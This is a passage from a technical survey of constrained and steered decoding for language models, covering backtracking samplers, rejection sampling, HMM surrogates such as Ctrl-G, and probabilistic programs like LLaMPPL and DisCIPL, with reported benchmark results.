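Starting again wastes most of a text when the mistake is near the end. Melcer and colleagues' approximately aligned decoding usually goes back only a few tokens. When it draws a forbidden text, it removes that text from the distribution and compares the old and new probabilities of each of its tokens, starting from the first. It keeps a token with probability new/old, or always if the new probability is higher. It replaces the first token it rejects with one drawn from the tokens whose probability has risen, then continues from there.

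In the two-token example, removing Ax lowers the probability of A from 90% to 8.3%, so the sampler keeps A about one time in eleven. It returns Ay 9.1% of the time, compared with 8.3% under the target and 90% under masking. The remaining error arises because the sampler rechecks earlier tokens only after drawing a forbidden text. If it draws Ay at the first attempt, it returns Ay without rechecking A.

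In the vowel experiment, this method needed 4.2 model calls per token. Human raters gave its texts an average of 4.5 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.6 for masking and 4.7 for unconstrained text. Masking often satisfied the constraint by misspelling words, such as "brn" for "brain". The evidence is limited because each method produced only 25 texts and only one rater scored each text.

*AdapTrack* corrects the remaining error by checking the possible next tokens at every step, even when it hasn't drawn a forbidden one. If much of their probability is on forbidden tokens, it may go back and redraw earlier tokens, based on the same ratio of new to old probabilities. In the PyTorch example, the probability of "matrix" falls from 60.46% to 0.55%, so the sampler nearly always goes back and chooses another token. In the two-token example, it returns Ay exactly 8.3% of the time. The paper proves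 that the texts the sampler has explored keep the relative probabilities they had under the base model.

Backtracking can improve accuracy substantially. One test used 419 functions from version 1 of the TensorFlow library, all of which need a longer name in version 2. With version 2, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B chose the right name 6% of the time without constraints, 11% with masking and 51% with backtracking. On 1,000 real files that use these functions, StarCoder2 7B scored 16% without constraints, 30% with masking and 41% with backtracking. Backtracking took about 20% more model calls than masking for version 1 names and 60% more for version 2 names. Limiting backtracking to between two and eight tokens preserved most of the gain.

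### Checking only the tokens that are drawn

Both masking and *AdapTrack* normally have to determine which of perhaps 100,000 tokens are allowed. Grammar software can compute much of this in advance, but a type checker or program analyser may have to run separately on every candidate. Adaptive weighted rejection sampling, which Lipkin and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead draws a token from the base model's distribution and checks only that token. If the token is forbidden, the sampler removes it and draws again from the rest. The token it accepts has exactly the same distribution as under masking. If the model gives most of its probability to allowed tokens, one or two checks are usually enough.

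The result still has the bias of masking, which importance weights can correct. Each step has a total probability for its allowed tokens, and a text's weight is the product of these totals. In the binary example, 00000 has a weight of 1/16 and every other valid string has a weight of 1, so weighting makes all valid strings equally probable again. But the totals are unknown here because the sampler has not checked every token.

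An unbiased estimate of each total is enough, because the product of such estimates still gives the right weight on average. One simple estimate takes a single extra draw. Suppose the sampler rejected tokens with a total probability of r before it accepted one. It draws again from the remaining tokens, including the accepted one, and estimates the allowed probability as 1 − r if the new token is allowed and as 0 if it isn't. If the true total is a, the new token is allowed with probability a/(1 − r), so the estimate averages to a. This estimate varies a lot, and Lipkin and colleagues use more draws to reduce the variance. Like all importance weights, these weights correct the bias only when the sampler chooses among several texts.

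### Estimating the chance of success from the parser's state

Özgü and colleagues estimate h in advance with a small model called SHIM. They sample 1,000 unconstrained texts from the base model and record, for each token, the parser and lexer states and whether the finished text was valid. SHIM learns to predict validity from these states and the candidate token. During generation, the decoder multiplies each allowed token's probability by SHIM's prediction and rescales the results to sum to one. This is outcome regression, as in the section on learned twist functions, except that it uses the parser and lexer states, which the masking software has already computed, in place of the entire text so far.

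They tested it with Mistral-7B on fourteen grammars for formulas about fixed-length binary numbers. The table gives averages over the fourteen.

| Method | KL divergence of target from sampler, in nats | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp, 100 samples | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, small neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |
| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |
| SHIM, next token only | 0.129 | 2.45 |

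The distortion from masking ranged from 0.006 to 0.522 nats. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, was almost as accurate as the neural network and ran faster than masking, probably because it avoided choices that force long completions. ASAp would have improved with more samples, but it was already the slowest method.

These divergences may understate the harm from masking. Özgü and colleagues compared probabilities only among the valid texts that appeared in 1,000 draws from the base model. Masking does the most damage by producing texts that the base model would almost never write, and few of these would appear in such a sample.

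SHIM guarantees valid output but not the right distribution, because two partial texts with the same parser state can have very different chances of success. Like other outcome regression methods, it learns little if the base model rarely succeeds. In a small test on four database queries, the logistic regression version reduced the divergence on three but raised it from 0.25 to 0.38 on the fourth, which joined two tables.

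### When the rule rejects good answers

All these corrections assume that the constraint is right. In June 2026, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues reported what happens when a constraint rejects valid programs (*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*). They tested six models with a TypeScript type checker that covers only part of the language and rejects, for example, a call to a function that the program defines later.

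The constrained models almost always solved fewer problems. At a low temperature, Qwen2.5-32B solved 82.3% of the HumanEval programming tasks without the constraint and 72.3% with it. In one case, a model was about to call `isPalindrome`, a function it would have defined further down. After the model wrote "is", the checker blocked the rest of the name, so the model called the built-in `isNaN` instead, and the program was valid but wrong. In other runs, the model repeated itself until it reached the time or length limit.

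A complete constraint helped the weaker models. Biagiola and colleagues had three models write TOML configuration files with a grammar that accepted every syntactically valid file. The share of files that matched the reference exactly rose from 31.3% to 48.1% for a 2-billion-parameter model and from 40.3% to 41.3% for a 32-billion-parameter model. It stayed at 62.5% for an 80-billion-parameter model, which rarely made syntax errors without the grammar. When the researchers changed the grammar to forbid spaces before equals signs, the largest model's score fell to 1.9% and most runs timed out, but forbidding comments had no such effect.

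Some of this damage may come from masking, because a file without those spaces can be just as correct. Biagiola and colleagues did not test a corrected sampler, but *AdapTrack* tested one with a modified version of the same TypeScript checker. On MBPP, a set of basic programming problems, StarCoder2 7B solved 56.7% without constraints, 52.1% with masking and 54.4% with backtracking. Correcting the distribution by backtracking therefore recovered half the loss here. The checker's own errors, which no sampler can repair, probably account for the rest.

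### Training the model under the mask

Another option is to train the model so that the mask rarely changes what it would write. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) does this with reinforcement learning and no labelled answers. For each input, the model writes several answers under the mask. A frozen copy of the original model scores each answer by how probable the answer is given the input and by how well the input can be predicted from the answer. The scoring uses probabilities without the mask, because the rescaling that follows masking would hide how unlikely an answer was.

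The experiments used Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to translate English into written sign-language notation, classify scientific abstracts and find names in text. Training improved scores by an average of 9.8 points over masking the untrained model and always taking the most likely allowed token. In the translation task, the smallest model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, rose from 0.34 to 0.57. Importance sampling and sequential Monte Carlo with ten particles scored 0.30 and 0.24. On classification, however, importance sampling scored 0.44 and the trained model scored 0.40.

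Generation is as fast as with ordinary masking, but each new grammar requires another round of training. The second score rewards answers that preserve information from the input, so the trained model's target isn't the base model conditioned on the grammar. The answers improve, but the gains don't measure how much of the distortion is gone.

### The case for plain masking

Masking needs only one pass of the language model per token, and every text it finishes is valid. None of the corrections improves on that guarantee, and several need much more computation. The distortion is also bounded, because masking only divides probabilities by numbers no greater than one and so never makes a valid text less likely than it was under the base model. The target probability of a valid text is its base probability divided by Z, so its masked probability is at least Z times its target probability. The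 total variation distance between the masked and target distributions is therefore at most 1 − Z.

If a model satisfies a grammar 95% of the time without masking, masking changes the probability of any event by at most five percentage points. This bound helps explain why the choice of method sometimes hardly matters. Melcer and colleagues tested StarCoder2 15B on BigCodeBench, a set of practical programming tasks, with a rule against calling functions that do not exist. The model broke this rule in about 5% of its programs. It solved 30.8% of the benchmark's tasks with masking and 31.6% with either of the two corrected methods.

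The limit is weaker for long texts. A model that makes a fatal mistake on average once every 1,000 tokens completes a 1,000-token text correctly only 37% of the time, so masking could in principle distort the distribution badly. The limit also gives no assurance when the constraint forbids the model's most likely answer, as in the TensorFlow tests.

Where masking is nearly harmless, exact sampling also takes little compute. If 95% of unconstrained samples are valid, rejection sampling needs about 1.05 attempts on average. A system could make two unconstrained attempts and use masking only if both failed. About one text in 400 would then come from the distorted distribution, and every finished text would still be valid.

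## Exact constraints through tractable surrogate models

The exact rule for a 0/1 constraint multiplies each next-token probability by h, the chance that the base model will go on to finish the text validly. Masking replaces h with 0 or 1, and learned estimates of h usually need new training for each kind of constraint. A surrogate model avoids both problems. It is a much simpler model trained to imitate the base model, and its own chance of finishing validly can be computed exactly. The base model's next-token probabilities are then multiplied by the surrogate's chance in place of h.

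### Hidden Markov models

The usual surrogate is a hidden Markov model, which has a fixed number of hidden states. At each step it moves to a new hidden state with probabilities that depend only on the current one, then draws a token with probabilities that depend only on the new state. Given the current hidden state, later tokens are independent of earlier ones, so the hidden state provides the bounded summary of the past that dynamic programming requires.

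Suppose a surrogate has two hidden states, sport and politics, and stays in the same state with probability 0.9. The word "goal" has probability 0.2 in the sport state and 0 in the politics state, and the constraint is that "goal" must appear. The calculation starts from the end of the text. With one token left, the chance of success is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 from sport and 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 from politics. With two tokens left, it is

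- from sport: 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.18) + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.312
- from politics: 0.1 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.18) + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.052

Each round uses only the numbers from the round before, so the work grows linearly with the length of the text, even though the number of possible texts grows exponentially.

The tokens so far determine how likely each hidden state is. If "striker" makes the sport state 90% likely and "minister" makes it 10% likely, then with two tokens left h is 0.286 after "striker" and 0.078 after "minister". The sampler therefore multiplies the large model's odds of choosing "striker" over "minister" by about 3.6.

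### Writing the constraint as an automaton

Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation*, introduced this approach for language models as GeLaTo. They sample texts from the base model and fit a hidden Markov model to them, which minimizes KL(p0 ‖ surrogate). This training doesn't use the constraint, so the same surrogate works for any constraint whose probability it can compute. GeLaTo's algorithm handles only required keywords, in any of their inflected forms, and the computation it needs can double with each extra keyword.

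*Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) describes Ctrl-G, which accepts any constraint written as a deterministic finite automaton. Such an automaton has a fixed number of states and reads one token at a time, and its current state and the token determine its next state. An automaton that requires the phrase "gets cold" needs one state for no progress, one for having just read "gets", and one for having read the whole phrase. Once it reaches the third state it stays there, and the text is valid if it finishes in that state.

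The backward calculation now keeps one number, b, for each combination of position t, hidden state z and automaton state s:

b(t, z, s) = sum over z′ of P(z′ | z) · [sum over v of P(v | z′) · b(t + 1, z′, s after v)]

At the maximum length, b is 1 if s is an accepting state and 0 otherwise. In the "goal" example, the automaton has the states "not yet" and "done", and b is always 1 for "done". During generation, the sampler computes h for each candidate token by averaging b over the possible hidden states.

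The calculation takes time proportional to n · m · k², where n is the maximum length, m the number of arrows in the automaton and k the number of hidden states. With 32 tokens, 100 arrows and 32,768 hidden states, this comes to about 3.4 trillion multiplications, but the sampler can store the table and reuse it for every text with the same constraint.

Automata can be combined with "and", "or" and "not", although the result may be large. For example, requiring five one-word keywords in any order takes 32 states, one for each possible subset of keywords already used. For infilling, Ctrl-G makes the given ending part of the constraint. The large model receives only the beginning as input, and the surrogate steers it towards the ending.

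### What is exact and what is approximate

If a token leaves no way to satisfy the constraint within the length limit, its h is zero and the sampler never draws it. Every finished text is therefore valid, as long as at each step at least one token has both a positive probability under the large model and a positive h. Ordinary masking doesn't guarantee valid text within a length limit. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* that a masked model writing JSON can keep opening brackets until it runs out of tokens.

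The surrogate's h is exact for the surrogate. However, the target distribution σ requires the base model's h, so the output follows σ only approximately. In the two-token example, consider a surrogate with one hidden state for the first token and another for the second. It knows how common each token is, but it forgets the first token before drawing the second. It therefore gives y a probability of 5.9% after either A or B, and estimates h(A) as 0.059 instead of 0.01. The sampler then draws A with probability

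0.9 × 0.059 / (0.9 × 0.059 + 0.1 × 1) = 35%

It returns Ay 35% of the time, compared with 90% under masking and 8.3% under the target. Even a surrogate that ignores the dependence between the two tokens removes most of the error, because it gives y a low probability. A surrogate with a separate hidden state for each of A, B, x and y could match the base model perfectly, which would make the sampler exact.

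Importance weights can correct the remaining error. Here the weight is 0.009/0.347 = 0.026 for Ay and 0.153 for each of Bx and By. The divergence KL(σ ‖ q) is 0.19 nats, compared with 1.84 for masking, so a few samples are enough. The surrogate's h can also serve as the twist function in sequential Monte Carlo.

Dang and colleagues use this combination. They treat the automaton as a hidden Markov model whose hidden states are its arrows, and multiply it with the surrogate to get a larger hidden Markov model. If an automaton can accept the same text by several paths, the product counts the text once for each path and so favours texts with many paths. The importance weights correct this too. In tests on function calls, keyword sentences and database queries, they report better outputs and convergence with far fewer particles than with masking as the proposal.

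### Early experiments

The first tests used GPT-2 large, a 2019 model, on CommonGen, a benchmark that asks for a natural sentence containing three to five given concepts. With 4,096 hidden states and a base model that had not been trained to use keywords, GeLaTo always included every concept. Its BLEU score was 29.0 out of 100, compared with 28.6 for the best search-based method. BLEU scores rose as training made the surrogate a better imitation of the base model. Ctrl-G's larger surrogate, with 32,768 hidden states, raised the score to 31.5. With FUDGE's learned classifier, only 47% of the outputs met the constraint.

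In 2024, Ctrl-G also used a larger model, TULU2-7B, with a surrogate of about 2 billion parameters trained on 5 million samples. The task was to continue a story or insert a passage into it, using given phrases, keeping to a given length, or both. The table gives average human ratings on a scale of 1 to 5. "Success" means the text met the constraint and had a rating above 3.

| Model | Continuation, quality | Continuation, success | Insertion, quality | Insertion, success |
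|---|---|---|---|---|
| TULU2-7B alone | 3.83 | 21% | 2.71 | 6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.38 | 43% | 2.27 | 2% |
| GPT-4 | 4.40 | 56% | 3.44 | 24% |
| TULU2-7B with Ctrl-G | 4.08 | 92% | 3.67 | 79% |

GPT-4 wrote better continuations but met the constraints much less often. However, every method produced 128 drafts and returned the most probable one, without first discarding the drafts that broke the rules. That simple check would probably have raised the other models' success rates considerably. Because each method returned its most probable draft, the experiment also did not test how closely the outputs follow σ. GeLaTo's experiments, which used beam search, did not test this either.

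Zhang and colleagues also tried the method on 293 grade-school mathematics problems for which TULU2-7B had failed to use all the numbers in the question. Requiring the numbers to appear in the reasoning raised accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, to 28.3%.

### Rules that need enormous automata

Some simple rules have no small deterministic automaton. Checking that the tenth token from the end is a keyword takes about 2^10 states, because the automaton must record which of the last ten tokens were keywords. A nondeterministic automaton needs only about eleven states, because it can follow several paths through the same text. At each keyword, one path starts counting the tokens that follow, while another continues to later keywords. In general, though, several paths may accept the same text, so counting the valid texts exactly is #P-complete.

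In *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs*, Sun and Meel (2026) instead estimate the surrogate's h for such automata. Their system, NFA-LM, works backwards from the end of the text and stores random samples of valid endings for each combination of hidden state and automaton state. It assigns each ending to a single path so that none is counted twice. They tested it on 500 constraints, with outputs of up to 64 tokens and surrogates of only 128 hidden states. The results below are for Gemma-4-E2B, a small open model.

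| Method | Valid outputs out of 500 | Average seconds | Quality of valid outputs, 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 227 | 1.0 | 2.70 |
| Masking | 500 | 2.5 | 1.84 |
| Ctrl-G | 217 | 155.6 | 2.71 |
| NFA-LM | 500 | 28.5 | 2.48 |

Masking met every constraint, but often awkwardly. In one case it finished a sentence, repeated the word "end" dozens of times and added the required words just before the length limit. Ctrl-G ran out of time or memory on most of the larger constraints. Sun and Meel attribute its slightly higher quality to its exact calculation, but NFA-LM's estimates were nearly exact wherever they could be checked. A more likely reason is that Ctrl-G's average leaves out the harder constraints.

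They prove that if the relative error of each estimate is at most ε, the total variation distance from exact surrogate-guided sampling is at most n · ε for n tokens. At their setting of ε = 0.1, the bound for 64 tokens is 6.4, which is uninformative because total variation distance cannot exceed 1. In the 232 cases where an exact calculation finished, the largest error they measured was 0.3%. If no error were larger than that, the bound would be about 0.2. The bound does not cover the difference between the surrogate and the language model.

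### Toxicity and style

A toxicity score is a matter of degree, and no automaton defines it. Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, make the sum manageable by restricting the classifier. It gives each token v in the vocabulary a weight w(v) between 0 and 1, and a text's score is the product of its tokens' weights. The average score of everything still to come, e, then follows a similar recursion:

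e(t, z) = sum over z′ of P(z′ | z) · e(t + 1, z′) · [sum over v of P(v | z′) · w(v)]

A new attribute requires only new weights, which take seconds to train. Multiplying the weights for two attributes combines them. Weng and colleagues did this to generate text that was political but not toxic. They also imitated 76 fictional and historical characters, with about three seconds of training for each.

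The TRACE experiments used GPT-2 large to generate 25 continuations of each prompt and measured the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. TRACE reduced this share from 25.4% to 2.6%, the same as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts. DPO made the wording less varied than the original model's, but TRACE did not. Generation took about 10% longer with TRACE. A version that sharpens the estimated probabilities reduced the share to 1.6%, but sharpening changes the target distribution.

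The classifier ignores word order, so it gives "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" the same score. Weng and colleagues confirm that neural classifiers predict toxicity more accurately. Their method still beat several that use neural classifiers, which suggests that, for this task, estimating the future text well can matter more than scoring it with a sophisticated classifier.

*Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* keeps a more flexible verifier and simplifies the distribution of futures instead. It samples a sentence, builds a tractable distribution over similar sentences and computes their average embedding (a list of numbers that represents meaning). It then uses this average to estimate the verifier's score. *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (2024) also builds a local distribution around a sampled text, but for hard constraints. It draws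 valid texts from this distribution and resamples them by importance weight.

### Better surrogates

A hidden Markov model can retain very little about the past. Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, give the example "they fired the coach after just one". Replacing "coach" with "employee" should make "season" a less likely next word, but it hardly changed their surrogate's predictions. They prove that the information the past gives about the future is at most the logarithm of the number of hidden states, which is 15 bits for 32,768 states.

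Their remedy uses the large model's internal representation of the text so far to predict the surrogate's hidden state. The rest of the surrogate stays the same for every text, so the sampler can still compute the backward table in advance. The remedy lowered the surrogate's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 10–15% overall and by 60% for the next token. It makes better use of the 15 bits available but doesn't raise that limit.

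The gains in the finished texts were smaller. On CommonGen, the BLEU score was 32.1, compared with 29.0 for the ordinary surrogate in the paper's table, but Ctrl-G had already reached 31.5 with a larger surrogate. The share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell only from 1.6% to 1.5%.

Hidden Markov models are a kind of probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products designed to make such calculations exact. Circuits can also help diffusion language models, which can predict many tokens at once but treat them as independent. *Breaking the Factorization Barrier in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) multiplies the model's predictions by a circuit to restore some of the dependencies between tokens.

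### What small automata cannot express

Programming languages and JSON allow brackets nested to any depth, which no finite automaton can track. Exact sums are still possible with hidden Markov models if the grammar gives each text only one parse. For grammars in general, Sun and Meel cite an approximation algorithm whose running time grows as the 57th power of the text's length, which is far too slow to use.

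Rules about meaning are even harder to encode. Outputs have a maximum length, so an automaton could enforce any rule, even "the proof is correct", by listing every permitted text. But that automaton would be astronomically large, and nobody knows how to build a small one. One can still apply such a rule through importance weights. Loula and colleagues divide potentials into those that are quick to compute, which guide each token, and slow ones, which affect only the weights. An automaton could keep a proof in the right format while a separate checker tests whether it is correct. The surrogate would then ensure that every draft had the right format, but it would not make a correct proof easier to find.

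## Probabilistic programs that steer generation

A sampler that combines a language model, a grammar and a separate checker normally needs its own code for weighting and resampling. Probabilistic programming removes most of the need to write this code. The user writes an ordinary program in which some lines draw random tokens and others change a weight. A general inference engine then runs many copies of the program in parallel and resamples them by sequential Monte Carlo.

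### A short program, line by line

This program asks for a sentence about the weather of at most eight words:

```
1  text = ""
2  repeat until text ends with a full stop:
3      word = sample(model, prompt + text)
4      text = text + word
5      condition(text has at most 8 words)
6  observe(model, text + "Topic:", "weather")
```

Suppose the engine runs four copies, each of which is a particle.

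- **Line 1** gives every particle an empty text and a weight of 1.
- **Lines 3 and 4** draw a different word for each particle, say "Rain", "It", "My" and "The". The weights stay at 1 because the words come from the model itself.
- **Line 5** multiplies a particle's weight by 1 if the condition holds and by 0 if it doesn't. If the fourth particle reaches a ninth word, its weight falls to 0, and the engine replaces it with a copy of another particle, say "It was cold and wet."
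- **Line 6** draws nothing. It multiplies each weight by the probability that the model would write "weather" after the sentence and the label "Topic:". This might be 0.6 for "Rain will fall all night.", 0.3 for each copy of "It was cold and wet." and 0.01 for "My brother sold his car."

The engine then picks one sentence with probability proportional to its weight, so it returns the rain sentence about half the time and the car sentence less than 1% of the time. The program's target is the base model's probability of the sentence, multiplied by the topic score and by 1 if the sentence meets the length requirement or 0 if it doesn't.

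This version wastes computation because it detects a long sentence only after the ninth word and tests the topic too late to change anything. The program could instead score the topic after every word, dividing each new score by the previous one so that the target stays the same.

### LLaMPPL

Lew and colleagues built these operations into LLaMPPL, a Python library. Its `sample` command can draw from a proposal instead of the specified distribution, in which case the engine multiplies the weight by the sampled value's probability under the specified distribution divided by its probability under the proposal. Two programs can therefore have the same target but need very different numbers of particles. They showed this with prompt intersection, where one completion has to be likely after two prompts. Drawing each token according to both prompts gave a higher lower bound on log Z than drawing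 from one prompt and weighting by the other.

LLaMPPL's engine makes several copies of each unfinished particle, extends each copy separately and then selects a smaller set of them without replacement. It adjusts the weights so that the estimate of Z stays unbiased. The procedure resembles beam search, but it samples completions instead of searching for the most probable one. With a large beam, a search for the most probable completion of "The Fed says" returned "no". The model gives this completion a probability of about one in 125,000, but each individual long completion is even less likely. Sampling does not have this bias towards short texts.

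### Cheap constraints and expensive checks

Loula and colleagues extended this system for tasks such as writing code, where the available checks differ greatly in cost. Quick checks, such as a grammar, restrict the tokens the sampler may draw, while slow ones, such as running a program or simulating a plan, only change the particles' weights. (For constraints of intermediate cost, the system estimates the mask at random, much as adaptive weighted rejection sampling does.)

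After each new token, the weight changes by the factor

(total probability of the allowed tokens) × φ(new text) / φ(old text)

where φ is the expensive check's score. The first part of the factor is the usual correction for masking. The ratios of φ cancel over a whole text, like those of a twist function, so the final weight includes the expensive check exactly once.

Because of this cancellation, the sampler can run the slow check only at intervals. A step without a check contributes a ratio of 1, and the ratio at the next check covers all the text added since the last one. For example, a database query needs checking only at the end of a clause. The only restriction is that the check may give a score of zero only when no later text could fix the problem, because a particle with zero weight can't recover. The check for Python code therefore ignores an unfinished last statement and runs only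 the complete ones.

Loula and colleagues tested the system on four tasks:

- **Goal inference:** write a formal goal for a block-stacking plan. The expensive check simulates the plan and tests whether it reaches the goal.
- **Molecules:** write a new drug-like molecule in a standard chemical notation. The check tests whether the partial molecule is chemically valid, and the result is a drug-likeness score from 0 to 1.
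- **Data science:** write Python code. The check runs the code so far on a test case and looks for errors. This task uses no grammar.
- **Text-to-SQL:** turn a question into a database query. The check tests whether each column belongs to the tables in the query.

The base model was Llama 3 70B for data science and Llama 3.1 8B for the other tasks. The table gives average scores with ten particles for six of the seven methods.

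| Method | Goal inference | Molecules | Data science | Text-to-SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.063 | 0.132 | 0.213 | 0.531 |
| Grammar mask | 0.086 | 0.189 | – | 0.559 |
| Mask and weight correction | 0.083 | 0.228 | – | 0.597 |
| Mask and expensive check | 0.289 | 0.392 | – | 0.581 |
| Mask, check and correction | 0.257 | 0.404 | 0.346 | 0.618 |
| Mask, check, correction and resampling | 0.419 | 0.577 | 0.407 | 0.620 |

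The expensive checks helped most, adding about 20 points on goal inference and molecules. Resampling added another 16 and 17 points on these tasks and 6 on data science, but made no difference to text-to-SQL. Correcting the weights for the mask added about 4 points on text-to-SQL, with or without the expensive check. It also added 4 on molecules without the check, but had no reliable effect on goal inference. Loula and colleagues conclude that masking may distort these tasks less than it distorts ordinary prose.

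Resampling also reduced the number of particles needed. On every task except goal inference, the full method with five particles did at least as well as importance sampling with fifty. The compute-intensive checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token.

Methods with better scores usually approximated the target more closely, but not always. On one representative problem per task, masking without weight correction was significantly further from the target than the corrected methods. Resampling brought the sampler closer to the target on goal inference and data science, but made no significant difference on molecules, the task where it raised scores most. One problem per task may be too few to detect an improvement.

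In a second test, which covered all the problems, Loula and colleagues grouped equivalent outputs and measured the correlation between each group's total weight and its score. The correlation for molecules rose from 0.22 with only a grammar to 0.57 with the slow check and 0.83 with resampling. For data science it reached only 0.37, so a program with a high weight was often wrong.

### Programs written by a language model

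Each type of task needs a new program, and *Self-Steering Language Models* (Grand, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write it. In their system, DisCIPL, a large model called the Planner reads the request and writes a LLaMPPL program. The engine runs the program with many copies of a small model, the Follower, which writes the text. If the program crashes, the Planner receives the error message and tries again, up to a set limit.

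One task asks for an 18-word sentence whose fourth, eighth and eleventh words are "Glasgow", "in" and "and". After the Follower writes three words, the program inserts "Glasgow" and multiplies the particle's weight by the probability the Follower gives that word. A particle that begins "The students at" is therefore more likely to survive than one that begins "The big brown". Another task asks for a shopping list within a budget. The program subtracts each price, gives the Follower the remaining amount and discards any list that exceeds the budget.

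Grand and colleagues used GPT-4o as the Planner and Llama-3.2-1B as the Follower. They gave the Planner example programs for other types of task but not for the type it had to solve. The table gives the percentage of valid outputs on sentences, paragraphs and a small set of puzzles that included poems and travel plans. A language model rated coherence on a ten-point scale.

| Method | Sentences | Paragraphs | Puzzles | Coherence of sentences |
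|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B alone | 4 | 60 | 8 | 9.0 |
| DisCIPL, rejection sampling | 11 | 79 | 25 | 8.6 |
| DisCIPL, importance sampling | 87 | 80 | 38 | 5.3 |
| DisCIPL, sequential Monte Carlo | 81 | 88 | 42 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4o alone | 24 | 87 | 25 | 9.1 |
| o1 alone | 95 | 99 | 82 | 7.7 |

With a program, the small model met the sentence constraints far more often than the large model that wrote the program, but wrote much less coherent sentences. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, did even better without a program. The quality of the program also mattered, since the share of valid puzzle answers rose from 42% to 70% when the Planner could see an expert's program for the same task.

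### Several models, one target

A program can also combine several language models. Multiplying their next-token probabilities at each step causes the same kind of error as masking. Suppose a second model matches the two-token base model except that after A it chooses y 99% of the time instead of x. Both models favour A as the first token, so the step-by-step product gives A a probability of 98.8%. Multiplying the probabilities of whole texts lowers this to 76%, because it accounts for the models favouring different tokens after A.

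*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* demonstrates the effect with GPT-2 and the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". The step-by-step product gave too much probability to "a great guy", which starts with a word that is likely after either prompt, and too little to "Carl Sagan". As a check, the researchers scored the same completions with a single prompt that asked for a physicist and author. These scores had a correlation of 0.96 with the whole-text product and 0.09 with the step-by-step product.

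Models with different vocabularies split the same text into different tokens, so their next-token probabilities are not comparable. The sampler therefore works with bytes, the units computers use to store characters. It converts each model into a next-byte model by adding the probabilities of the token sequences that spell the same text. An exact sum would take too long, so the sampler tracks only a limited number of these sequences.

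The researchers combined pairs of prompts or pairs of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Ensembles usually beat their better member, except on multiple-choice questions. The best rule overall scored each text by the lower of its two probabilities, which favours texts that are plausible under both models. Averaging the probabilities cannot beat the better member, because the ensemble's accuracy is then the average of the two accuracies. If two models are right 60% and 80% of the time, the ensemble is right 70% of the time, however well the sampler works. So a closer approximation to the target mostly went with higher accuracy when the target used the minimum or product of the two probabilities, but not when it used their average. The ensembles also used more computation, since each answer required scoring ten particles under two models or prompts.

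### Grammar for language learners

A tutor might want a chatbot to use a particular construction, such as "enjoy" followed by a verb ending in "-ing". *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that does this with two checks. During generation, a quick text search reduces a penalty once "enjoy" appears. A slower grammatical parser then examines the finished reply and rejects near misses such as "enjoy something", where the word ending in "-ing" isn't a verb.

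On five constructions, increasing the number of particles from one to eight raised the success rate of a model with half a billion parameters from 58% to 98%. The best earlier result was 96%, from a model 140 times larger. However, this test is weak evidence for steering during generation, because eight independent replies and a final check would succeed 99.9% of the time if each reply had a 58% chance of success. When replies were limited to about 3,400 word forms that advanced beginners know, eight particles still succeeded 94% of the time.

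A harder test required up to six constructions in one reply. Llama 3.1 8B produced on average 49% of the required constructions with one particle and 78% with 32. The best earlier method, which trained a classifier for each construction, reached 69%. With 32 particles, though, the model wrote about 60 words a minute on the simpler task, which is slower than learners usually read.

GPT-5.4 wrote the checks for the harder test and later for nearly all of the 1,222 skills in a standard list of English grammar. With these checks, the 8-billion-parameter model succeeded on 89% of the easiest skills and 75% of the hardest. GPT-5.4 alone scored higher, at 95% and 96%, so the main benefit is that a small model can run on a learner's own device. A language model judged the results, and no learners took part.

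### Misplaced checks and missing rules

These systems still need someone to choose intermediate scores that predict success. McCurdy and colleagues had to rewrite the checks for 8 of the 29 skills in their second experiment. In tests by Grand and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote valid grant proposals 98% of the time by itself. When it wrote programs for the small model, only 20% of the proposals were valid, and 40% of the runs ended in program errors.

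A correct score can also do harm if resampling happens at the wrong time. One of the DisCIPL tasks asks for a sentence that contains given words, such as "rising". The programs drew words using a prompt that listed the required words, then reweighted the particles to match a prompt that asked only for a sensible sentence. If "rising" has a probability of 0.2 under the first prompt and 0.002 under the second, a particle that uses it keeps a hundredth of its weight. Resampling after every word then tends to remove the particles closest to meeting the requirement. Success declined when the number of particles rose above eight, and drawing whole sentences and then checking them worked better (78% valid, against 53%).

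Grand and colleagues suggest letting every particle continue until it reaches a required word before resampling. All the particles would have lost a similar amount of weight by then, so the comparison would be fair. But the Planner usually used one-word steps, even when given an expert's program. Loula and colleagues did something similar for Python, resampling only after each particle had completed a line.

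Finally, a program enforces only the rules its author can write down. A database query can parse, use the right columns and still answer the wrong question. One skill on the grammar list is using "but" to add an unexpected contrast. A parser can find the word and the two clauses it joins, but it can't determine whether the contrast is unexpected. The program could use a language model to check this, as the weather example does for the topic, but the rule would be only as reliable as that model's checks.

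## Markov chain Monte Carlo and sampling from the sharpened base model

Markov chain Monte Carlo starts from one text and revises it by random moves, whereas a particle sampler writes many texts at once and normally never goes back to change a token. If the moves follow the right rule, then in the long run the chain visits each text in proportion to its target probability. The sampler stops after a fixed number of moves and returns its current text. The backtracking sampler VGB is also a Markov chain, but it adds or deletes one token at a time.

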